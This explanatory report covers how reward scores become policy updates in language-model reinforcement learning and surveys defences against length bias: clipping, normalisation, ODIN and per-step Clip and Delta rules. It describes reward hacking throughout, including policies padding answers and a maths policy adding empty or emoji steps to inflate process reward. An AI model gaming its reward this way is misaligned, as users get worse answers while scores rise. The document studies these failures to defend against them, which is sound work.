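# Reward shaping, clipping and normalisation as defences against superficial reward signals in language-model reinforcement learning

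## How a reward score becomes a policy update, and how length gets rewarded

Most language models that answer questions or follow instructions have gone through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score only approximates quality. If it also rises with surface features such as length, bullet points or stock phrases, the model learns to produce those, since padding an answer is usually easier than improving it.

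Reward shaping, in the broad sense, covers any change that engineers make to the score before it is used to update the model's weights. Clipping replaces scores beyond a bound with the bound. Normalisation rescales scores using their average and spread. Other operations apply a function that levels off at high scores, or subtract a penalty for length. None of these operations changes how the original score is produced, and what they can achieve depends on how a single number is turned into changes to billions of weights.

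### From prompt to score

The model being trained is the *policy*, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible response $y$, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training loop. The policy samples a response to a training prompt, a scorer returns one number for the whole response, and the optimiser takes a gradient step. The *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, computes the probability of the same text, which shows how far the policy has drifted. The loop repeats for thousands of batches or more.

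For mathematics and code, the scorer can be a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs a set of tests. Its output is a *verifiable reward*, usually 0 or 1. Open-ended requests allow no such check, so developers train a *reward model*: a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, $R(x,y)$. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person (or another AI model) chose. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

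$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible under this formula. If two responses have equal scores, the rater has a 50% chance of picking either one. A gap of 1 between the scores raises the chance of picking the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%.

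The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt changes none of the predicted choices. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to an arbitrary offset for each prompt, and a score of 6.0 means very little by itself. The likelihood of a correctly predicted choice also keeps rising slightly as the gap between the scores widens, so nothing in the setup stops a reward model from giving some responses very large scores.

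### From score to gradient

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, averaged over prompts and over the responses that the policy samples. Sampling a token is a discrete event, so the optimiser cannot simply differentiate through it. The way round is the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that samples can estimate:

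$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The sum over tokens $t$ gives the direction in weight space that makes this response more likely, and the reward multiplies that direction. The reward doesn't identify which words led to the score, so if a response contains one good paragraph and five empty ones, the same multiplier applies to all six.

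In this raw form the estimate is very noisy, and a response with a mediocre positive score still becomes more likely. Practitioners therefore subtract a *baseline* $b(x)$, an estimate of how well the policy usually does on the prompt. The difference, $A = R(x,y) - b(x)$, is called the *advantage* and replaces $R$ in the formula. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled tokens, and a negative one lowers it. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. In any single batch, though, the baseline determines which responses the update makes more likely and which it makes less likely.

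The common algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) gets its baseline from a *critic*, also called the value function. The critic is a second network, usually another copy of the language model with a numerical output. At each token, it predicts the return, which is the total reward from there to the end of the response. PPO trains the critic to minimise the squared error between its prediction and the actual return. In its simplest form, PPO also uses the return minus the prediction as the advantage for the policy.

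*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) does without the critic. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO gives every token in response $i$ the same advantage. It saves memory by not using a critic and avoids the difficulty of training one, but its divisors introduce their own biases.

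Both algorithms usually take a few gradient steps on each batch, Lambert gives one to four as common practice, and after the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO and GRPO correct for this with the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \cdot)/\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid \cdot)$, the token's probability now divided by its probability at sampling time, and they maximise

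$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

Under *ratio clipping*, the gradient for a token with a positive advantage is zero until the next batch once the token's probability rises above $1+\varepsilon$ times its earlier value. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its probability drops below $1-\varepsilon$ times its earlier value.

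The last ingredient is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how different two probability distributions are, and the training objective charges the policy for its divergence from the reference model at a rate $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

PPO implementations traditionally subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token, so it affects both the critic and the advantage. GRPO normally adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, and many projects that train on verifiable rewards have dropped it. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has a closed form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. Multiplying all rewards by a constant $c$ therefore has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$, as Lamparth and colleagues note. This means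 that rescaling rewards also changes how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, unless a later step divides the scale out again.

### Four responses to one prompt

In this invented example, the policy samples four responses to one prompt. The reward model scores them, and a careful reader ranks them separately. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group mean, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

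| Response | Tokens | Reward | Reader's rank | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 1.0 | 2 | −1.0 |
| B | 180 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | 90 | −0.5 | 4 | −2.5 |
| D | 600, mostly padding | 6.0 | 3 | +4.0 |

The mean reward is 2.0 and only D scores above it, so the update makes D more likely and the other three less likely, including B, which the reader liked best. The reward model ranks A, B and C correctly, and its one mistake is to reward padding too much.

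That one mistake gives D a large positive advantage and also raises the baseline above the rewards of the other three responses. Without D, the mean of those three would be 0.67 and their advantages would be +0.33 for A, +0.83 for B and −1.17 for C, which is about what the reader would want. Dividing by the standard deviation would shrink all four advantages in the table without changing their signs. A critic that had learned to predict 2.0 for this prompt would cause much the same problem in PPO.

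A KL penalty doesn't help much either. By the closed form above, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of D against B by $e^{4.5/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ that is a factor of 90, but practical coefficients are far smaller. Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02 in their GRPO experiment, which would make the factor $e^{225}$. Real training runs stop long before they reach that optimum, but the updates push toward it from the first step.

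### Reward hacking

If training continues this way, the average score rises from 2.0 towards 6.0 while the reader gets worse answers. The score used in training is the *proxy reward*, and *reward hacking* means that the proxy reward rises while true quality stalls or falls. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, describe it as optimising an imperfect proxy and ending up with poor performance on the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a higher proxy reward must lower the true one. The looser definition is more useful for judging defences against padding, because a policy that triples the length of its answers without changing their content has still learned the wrong thing.

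Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive to collect at the scale needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices and then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later declined, while the proxy score kept rising. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier along the curve but did not change the curve itself, although they warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues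 (2024) later found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Any defence that works by slowing the policy down may therefore postpone the peak and the decline without raising the peak.

### How length gets into the reward

A reward model that scores padding at 6.0 has usually learned this from its training data, because people and AI judges tend to choose longer answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that preferred responses were longer on average in all four of the large preference datasets they examined. In comparisons from the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models, winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 did the judging,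 the averages were 325 and 239.

Some of the preference for longer answers is legitimate, since a longer answer often contains more information, but reward models can amplify that preference. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three datasets in which the longer response won only 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time. Among eight responses to the same prompt, scores from reward models trained on these datasets correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The dataset with the weakest preference for length therefore produced the strongest correlation.

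Singhal and colleagues studied how a mild preference for length could become a strong bias by tracking the gap between preferred and rejected scores for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which suggests that the reward model learned little from them. The pairs on which it became confident were largely ones where the longer response had won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had mostly given the higher score to a longer response that had lost. A feature like length, which is easy to detect and predicts the preferred response slightly more often than not, can dominate the reward when the rest of the signal is hard to learn. Zhang and colleagues showed that a small amount of data can produce a similar bias in formatting. They removed every example containing lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest,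 which showed almost no preference for lists (51%). Adding pairs that favoured lists, amounting to 0.7% of the data, raised the preference to 77.5%.

In the same study, Singhal and colleagues measured how the bias affected the policy. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on WebGPT (human comparisons of long answers to open questions), Stack (technical answers from StackExchange, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogue replies, with the better and worse versions generated automatically). Average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To separate the effect of length from other changes, they grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. Gains within these ranges accounted for only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack,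 where the starting model's responses were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

A further experiment dropped the learned reward model and rewarded the policy for length alone, using $1 - |\mathrm{len}(y)/L - 1|$ for a target length $L$. A panel of simulated annotators, language models prompted to stand in for human raters, preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's 56%, 59% and 64% of the time. With the learned reward model, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

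The annotators may like long text, as the paper concedes, but two results suggest that length alone doesn't explain the length-trained policy's gains. When the experimenters sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the win rates were only 48%, 57% and 52%, even though on WebGPT and RLCD these answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Training for length without the KL penalty also removed half of the policy's gain on WebGPT (53% instead of 56%) and nearly all of it on RLCD (51% instead of 64%). The experimenters guess that the penalty prevents repetitive filler, so the policy has to fill the extra space with descriptive prose. Training for length can therefore add more than padding, which makes the bias harder to remove cleanly.

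Singhal and colleagues also tried several remedies, four of which acted during PPO: tripling the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12, swapping overlong responses out of the batch, adding a length term to the reward, and rescaling rewards by a moving average and standard deviation. The table gives average length and, in brackets, the win rate against standard PPO, where 50% means no change in judged quality.

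| Change to PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Standard PPO | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| Higher KL coefficient | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Overlong responses removed | 127 (48%) | failed | failed |
| Length term in the reward | failed | failed | 72 (44%) |
| Rewards rescaled | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |

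"Failed" means that the reward never rose during training. In the other runs, length still grew from its starting point and the final reward was lower than standard PPO's. Rescaling on WebGPT appears to give the best trade-off, cutting nearly half the tokens with almost no drop in win rate, but on RLCD it lowered the win rate by nine points. These changes left the share of the reward gain that came from length roughly the same, so they moved the policy less far in the same direction.

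Remedies aimed at the reward model had larger but less predictable effects. Balancing the Stack data so that longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often cut the policy's answers to 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and the policy beat standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance (52.6% accuracy), and on RLCD it only slightly reduced the correlation between reward and length, from 0.67 to 0.62. Adding pairs in which the rejected response answered a different prompt roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT without hurting accuracy, but on RLCD the resulting policy wrote longer answers than standard PPO and lost to it. Removing the pairs on which the reward model was most confident mostly hurt its accuracy.

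These were small models by today's standards, and the judges were simulated. Newer reward models still respond to length, although the direction now varies. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make responses wordier without otherwise changing them, and preference models picked the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, preparing for each problem a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to about 477 words. A reward model unaffected by verbosity would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or padded, and none of the five did. An older model, built on the DeBERTa architecture, favoured the padded version. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the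 training data against length bias, were overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. A defence that assumes long answers always score too high would make those recent models worse.

The bias's effect on the policy also depends on the training prompts. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) reports that training with a reward model on mathematics prompts gave AlpacaEval answers averaging 400 tokens, against 668 for the base model, while training with the same kind of reward on chat prompts gave 729. Runs with verifiable rewards stayed near 440. Adjusting for length and formatting took only 2.4 to 2.9 points off the win rates on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, and didn't change the ranking of the runs, so the longer answers were not all padding.

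### Where to intervene

An engineer can change the numbers at four points between the scorer and the weights, and the choice of point affects what they can do about response D.

Changing the raw reward is the earliest intervention and has the widest effect. Lowering D's reward shrinks D's advantage and, by lowering the group mean, raises the other answers' advantages, which can turn B's −0.5 positive. Transforming the raw reward can also erase real differences between good answers, because it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether a high score came from padding or merit.

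A change to the advantage is made after the baseline has been subtracted from the reward. Capping advantages at +1.0 would weaken the push towards D and leave B's advantage at −0.5. Multiplying advantages by a positive number changes the size of the update for a given response but not its direction.

Limiting the critic's loss, which is possible only in PPO, is a less direct method. It affects how fast the baseline follows the rewards but leaves the rewards unchanged. Finally, clipping the policy ratio limits how far one batch can move each token's probability. D still becomes more likely, but over more updates.

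People use "value clipping" for two unrelated operations. Some mean clipping reward scores, so that any score above 5, say, becomes 5. In PPO code, the term usually refers to limiting how far the critic's new prediction can move from its prediction at sampling time before the loss treats the excess differently (the limit is 0.2 in Lambert's example code). The first operation acts at the start of the path from score to update and the second at the end, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Below, *reward clipping* means the operation on scores and *value clipping* means the one on the critic.

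## Clipping the reward at a fixed bound

The simplest change to a raw reward is to cap it. Given a bound $c > 0$, reward clipping replaces the score $r$ with

$$\mathrm{clip}(r, -c, c) = \max(-c, \min(r, c)).$$

A one-sided version, $\min(r, c)$, caps only high scores and keeps all the differences between low ones. Another version subtracts the mean of the scores seen in training, divides by their standard deviation and clips the result to $[-\delta, \delta]$, which amounts to limiting the raw score to within $\delta$ standard deviations of the mean.

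### From Atari to language models

Clipping entered deep reinforcement learning as a way to train on many video games with the same settings. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks on seven Atari games from the screen image alone, with the same architecture and algorithm for every game. Scores differ enormously between Atari games. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) gives a maximum of 10 points for Surround and 89 million for Video Pinball. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recounts that Mnih's team clipped every reward to [−1, 1] in the 2015 version of the system so that one learning rate could serve all the games.

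The drawback of clipping was that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost is worth at least 100 points and a pellet 25, but after clipping each is worth 1, as van Hasselt and colleagues (2016) noted in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. Agents trained with clipped rewards still often did well. In the experiments in *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping gave a clearly higher mean score than the other scaling methods. The paper's explanation is that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to suit the way many Atari games are built.

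That explanation doesn't apply to language models. An Atari agent can collect hundreds of rewards in one game, so clipping each one doesn't cap their total. A response to a prompt normally gets a single score, so clipping it caps the whole return. Atari researchers trusted the game's score and clipped rewards to make them similar in size, whereas clipping a reward model's scores is meant to limit the effect of high scores that may be wrong.

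Reward clipping reached language models through PPO code. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found that the standard PPO implementation clipped rewards, usually to [−5, 5] or [−10, 10]. This was one of several additions that the original PPO paper barely described or left out. PPO needed many of them to reach its published performance, but that finding covers the additions together, not reward clipping alone. DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's open-source code for training on human preferences, also clips rewards, according to Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *ODIN*. OpenRLHF, another current open-source library, lists a clip range for the reward in its *Common CLI Options*.

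Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, tested the version based on the mean and standard deviation on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Chinese dialogue data. Under plain PPO, the reward kept rising, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses better, and the model's text became longer and more predictable. Clipping steadied the training, but even with $\delta = 0.3$, one of the steadier settings, the warning signs kept increasing, and the team inferred that longer training would lead to the same collapse. Only a penalty on KL divergence or on the policy's entropy (a measure of how varied its output is) kept training stable for long. One possible reason is that the cap rises with the mean as the policy learns to score higher, so higher scores continue to earn more reward.

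### What a bound does to four responses

With $c = 2$, the score of the padded response D from the earlier example drops from 6.0 to 2.0, and the other three scores stay the same. The group mean falls from 2.0 to 1.0. The table gives the advantages for this bound and two tighter ones, again without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Response | No clipping | $c = 2$ | $c = 1.5$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
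| A (reader's rank 2) | −1.0 | 0 | +0.13 | +0.38 |
| B (rank 1) | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.63 | +0.38 |
| C (rank 4) | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1.38 | −1.13 |
| D (rank 3, padded) | +4.0 | +1.0 | +0.63 | +0.38 |

At $c = 2$ the lower mean makes B's advantage positive, but D still has the largest advantage, twice B's. A bound of 1.5 makes B and D tie, and a bound of 1 adds A to the tie. No bound can put D below B, because clipping can make two rewards equal but can't reverse their order.

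A tie at the cap still helps when there is a KL penalty. At the penalised optimum, responses at the cap all get the same multiplier, $e^{c/\beta}$, so they keep the proportions they had under the reference model. If that model rarely wrote 600 tokens of padding, the optimal policy will rarely choose it over a short answer with the same score. But this works only if the good short answers reach the cap. At $c = 2$, D still scores 0.5 more than B, and with $\beta = 0.02$ the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of D against B by $e^{25}$, about 72 billion. Without clipping the factor was $e^{225}$, so the cap greatly weakens the incentive to pad, but the optimal policy still favours padding.

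Clipping loses signal when responses score above the bound. Suppose the policy also samples a short, excellent answer that scores 4.0. With $c = 2$, it ties with D, and both get the same advantage. If every response sampled for a prompt scores above the bound, all the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty contributes to the update from that prompt.

Using a fixed bound also assumes that a score of 2 means the same thing on every prompt, but preference training leaves each prompt's scores with an arbitrary offset. Adding 3 to all four scores puts every score above 2, so clipping erases all the differences. Subtracting 5 instead leaves A, B and C at −2 after clipping and D at 1.0, which gives advantages of −0.75 for the three shorter answers and +2.25 for D. The same reward model and bound can therefore produce no training signal on one prompt and a signal that rewards almost nothing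 but padding on another.

### Searching for a good bound

Chen and colleagues ran a large search to find out how far such settings can hold back padding. They started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and trained a reward model on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They then trained policies on 7,494 prompts with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that has no critic. ReMax takes as its baseline the reward of the response that the policy writes under greedy decoding, which means always picking the likeliest next token. In both cases they clipped the reward model's score and left the KL penalty unclipped:

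$$\hat r(x,y) = \mathrm{clip}(R(x,y), -c, c) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Vicuna's on 300 open-ended prompts, seeing every pair in both orders because it tends to favour one position. Each policy's *win score* was $50 + 100\,(n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}})/n$, so 50 means equal wins and losses. Because GPT-4 also favours long answers, the experimenters plotted win scores against average length and looked at the best score each setting reached at a given length. Vicuna's own answers averaged 220 tokens.

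The PPO search covered three learning rates, four KL coefficients from 0.0025 to 0.02, three ratio bounds $\varepsilon$ (0.1, 0.2 and 0.4), three sizes for the pool of sampled responses, and three reward-clipping settings ($c = 2$, $c = 4$ and no clipping). There were 324 combinations, though some runs with the smallest KL coefficient never finished.

A well-chosen $c$ raised PPO's win score at lengths close to Vicuna's. Clipping also helped ReMax, but a bound of $c = 1$ hindered learning, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the policy losing access to higher-reward responses. They advise careful tuning, as Zheng's team did earlier.

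The remaining settings behaved differently depending on whether clipping was on:

- **KL coefficient.** Without clipping, a larger $\beta$ kept answers from growing, but it did so by holding the policy near Vicuna, and win scores fell. With clipping, the choice of $\beta$ made little difference at lengths near Vicuna's, and runs with a large $\beta$ did surprisingly well.
- **Ratio bound.** Without reward clipping, a smaller $\varepsilon$ raised the best win scores by about 2.5 points. With it, 0.1 and 0.4 both beat 0.2, a pattern with no obvious reading.
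- **Reusing older responses.** A larger pool means that more of the training responses come from an earlier version of the policy, which ought to have learned less padding. In practice a larger pool made long answers more likely and didn't improve the scores, with clipping or without.

The experimenters could not turn this pattern into a rule for choosing the settings together. Some of it may be noise. If a policy wins, ties and loses a third of the time each, the standard error of its win score over 300 prompts is almost 5 points. Differences between the policies are more reliable than that because they all answered the same prompts, but picking the best run at each length favours lucky ones. A gain of 2.5 points is therefore weak evidence for a particular $\varepsilon$, and the odd result for 0.2 may be due to chance.

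The search supports the narrower claim that clipping can improve the trade-off between judged quality and length. But the useful bound depends on the reward model's scale and the rest of the training recipe, so researchers have to find it again for each project.

### Taking length out of the reward model instead

Chen and colleagues preferred to change the reward model, and the comparison puts clipping's gains in proportion. Their model, which they named ODIN, has two outputs computed from the same internal features: a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Training fits the sum of the two to human choices with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. An extra term steers the length information towards one side:

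$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch. Minimising the expression pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation with length towards one. A further term pushes the weight vectors of the two outputs towards being perpendicular. Reinforcement learning then uses $r^Q$ and discards $r^L$.

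| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy on all test pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy where people chose the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy where people chose the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost vanishes, and accuracy falls by less than one point. The lower half of the table shows less improvement. People chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. Combined with the accuracies, this implies that the ordinary reward model gave the longer response a higher score in about 78% of pairs, and that the quality score was still higher for the longer response in about 73%. A likely reason is that the training term measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, while a test pair compares two responses to the same prompt. The policy's advantages also depend on comparing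 responses to the same prompt, so some reward for length probably remained.

At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained on ODIN's quality score had higher win scores than the best runs with the ordinary reward model, for both PPO and ReMax, even though the ordinary runs used clipping, a length penalty and a larger hyperparameter search. The length penalty alone helped less than ODIN. Eight college students compared answers from policies matched for length, on 60 prompts per comparison, and preferred ODIN's answers to those from a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the ODIN policies matched or slightly exceeded Vicuna's scores.

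ODIN requires someone to know beforehand which superficial feature to remove. Researchers at Google DeepMind made this point in slides for a 2025 conference. They contrasted ODIN, which targets a single artefact that has already been observed, with their own method, which augments the preference data to train a reward model that ignores artefacts more generally. A cap on the score doesn't require this knowledge because it limits the reward from any feature, but it also limits the reward for quality by the same amount.

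### When every reasoning step earns a reward

So far each response has received one score. For mathematics problems, developers sometimes add a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution between 0 and 1 by how likely it is to be correct. The return is then a sum over steps, so capping each score no longer caps the total.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5 and each step earned its process score, so six empty steps scoring 0.98 each were worth more than a correct answer. The policy learned to write more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93. Later steps shrank to a single word or an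 emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20, but they still added to the total, which reached 146.42.

Their *Clip* rule picks a threshold $\eta$ and replaces the score $r_k$ of step $k$ with

$$\min(r_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

With $\eta = 0.9$, for example, a step that scored 0.98 gets a reward of 0 and one that scored 0.12 gets $-0.78$. Subtracting $\eta$ is essential because a plain cap, $\min(r_k, 0.9)$, would still give every extra step a reward of up to 0.9, and these rewards would add up as clipped Atari rewards do. Under the Clip rule, repeating a good step adds nothing to the total reward, and adding a nonsensical one lowers it. However, the rule could lead a policy to skip necessary steps, since it never loses step reward by leaving one out. Only the reward for a correct answer and lower scores for the steps after the gap discourage this.

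The *Delta* rule pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one's. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$\tilde r_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ r_k & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K \end{cases}$$

Added up from step $k$ onwards, the intermediate scores cancel:

$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_k$$

Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, followed by a final answer. The Delta rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, for a total of 0.9. If the policy inserts two filler steps that score 0.95 after the first step, the rewards become −0.05, 0, 0.15, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. The total is still 0.9, so filler no longer accumulates reward.

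However, the update can still favour an easy step locally. Gao and colleagues derive that it multiplies the gradient for the tokens in step $k$ by the sum of that step's own score and the reward for a correct answer. If an easy step and a harder, more useful one lead to the right answer equally often, then at any given point an easy step that scores 0.98 is reinforced more than a harder one that scores 0.7.

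The next table gives accuracy on the MATH benchmark after training, with greedy decoding and ordinary sampling. Every trained model also received the reward for correct answers.

| Added step reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| None (correct answers only) | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
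| Normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Training on raw step scores ruined the model within one epoch (a pass through the training questions). Normalising the scores delayed the damage by a few epochs, and both bounding rules prevented it for all five epochs of training. The damage was measured by accuracy on checked answers, the quality that the step scores were supposed to improve, so this is stronger evidence than a smaller rise in length would be. Two other remedies were dividing the step scores by the number of steps and applying a constant penalty per step. When the experimenters padded solutions by hand, either remedy could still score a repetitive solution above the original.

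The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists Clip and Delta among the remedies for length bias. The two rules do less to improve learning. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding step rewards with both rules changed greedy accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with rewarding correct answers alone, and raised sampled accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Once the rules had removed the incentive for repetition, the process reward model gave the policy only a little information beyond the answer check.

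## Rescaling rewards with running averages

Choosing a clipping bound requires knowing how large a reward model's scores are, which can change between training runs. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model four times with different random seeds. On the same validation data, the four models' average scores had a standard deviation of 2.4, although the scores within each model had a typical spread of only about 1.4. A score of 3 could therefore be ordinary for one model and very high for another. Normalisation uses the measured average and spread of the scores to put rewards on a standard scale.

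### The formulas in use

| Method | Formula | Source of the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed normalisation | $(r-\mu_0)/\sigma_0$ | Responses scored before training |
| Running normalisation | $(r-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$ | Scores seen in training so far |
| Batch whitening | $(r-\mu_B)/\sigma_B$ | Scores in the current batch |
| Min-max scaling | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | Lowest and highest scores |
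| Batch-wide advantage normalisation | $(A-\mathrm{mean}_B(A))/\mathrm{std}_B(A)$ | Advantages in the current batch |

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, normalised rewards with fixed statistics, scaling the reward model so that its scores for the starting model's responses had mean 0 and variance 1. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO code does something similar, with statistics from a separate calibration dataset. PPO-max, which *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* recommends, instead normalises rewards using their historical mean and variance, then clips the result.

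"Whitening" usually means giving a set of numbers mean 0 and variance 1. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) whitened their reward model's scores in *Llama 2*. Lambert uses "normalisation" only for scaling to between 0 and 1, as min-max scaling does. Lambert describes both operations as aids to stability and whitening as the stronger of the two.

Batch-wide advantage normalisation is the central step of REINFORCE++, an algorithm without a critic that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *REINFORCE++*. Its basic version samples one response per prompt and gives token $t$ the advantage

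$$A_t = R(x,y) - \beta \sum_{i \ge t} \log \frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i \mid \cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid \cdot)},$$

then subtracts the batch mean of these values and divides by their standard deviation. A second version samples several responses per prompt and subtracts each group's mean reward before normalising over the batch. It keeps the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss.

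PopArt is a precursor of these methods. Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed it in 2016 as an alternative to clipping Atari rewards. It rescales the critic's training targets with running statistics and adjusts the critic's last layer at the same time, so that the critic's predictions in the original units stay the same.

### Shifts, scale and the KL penalty

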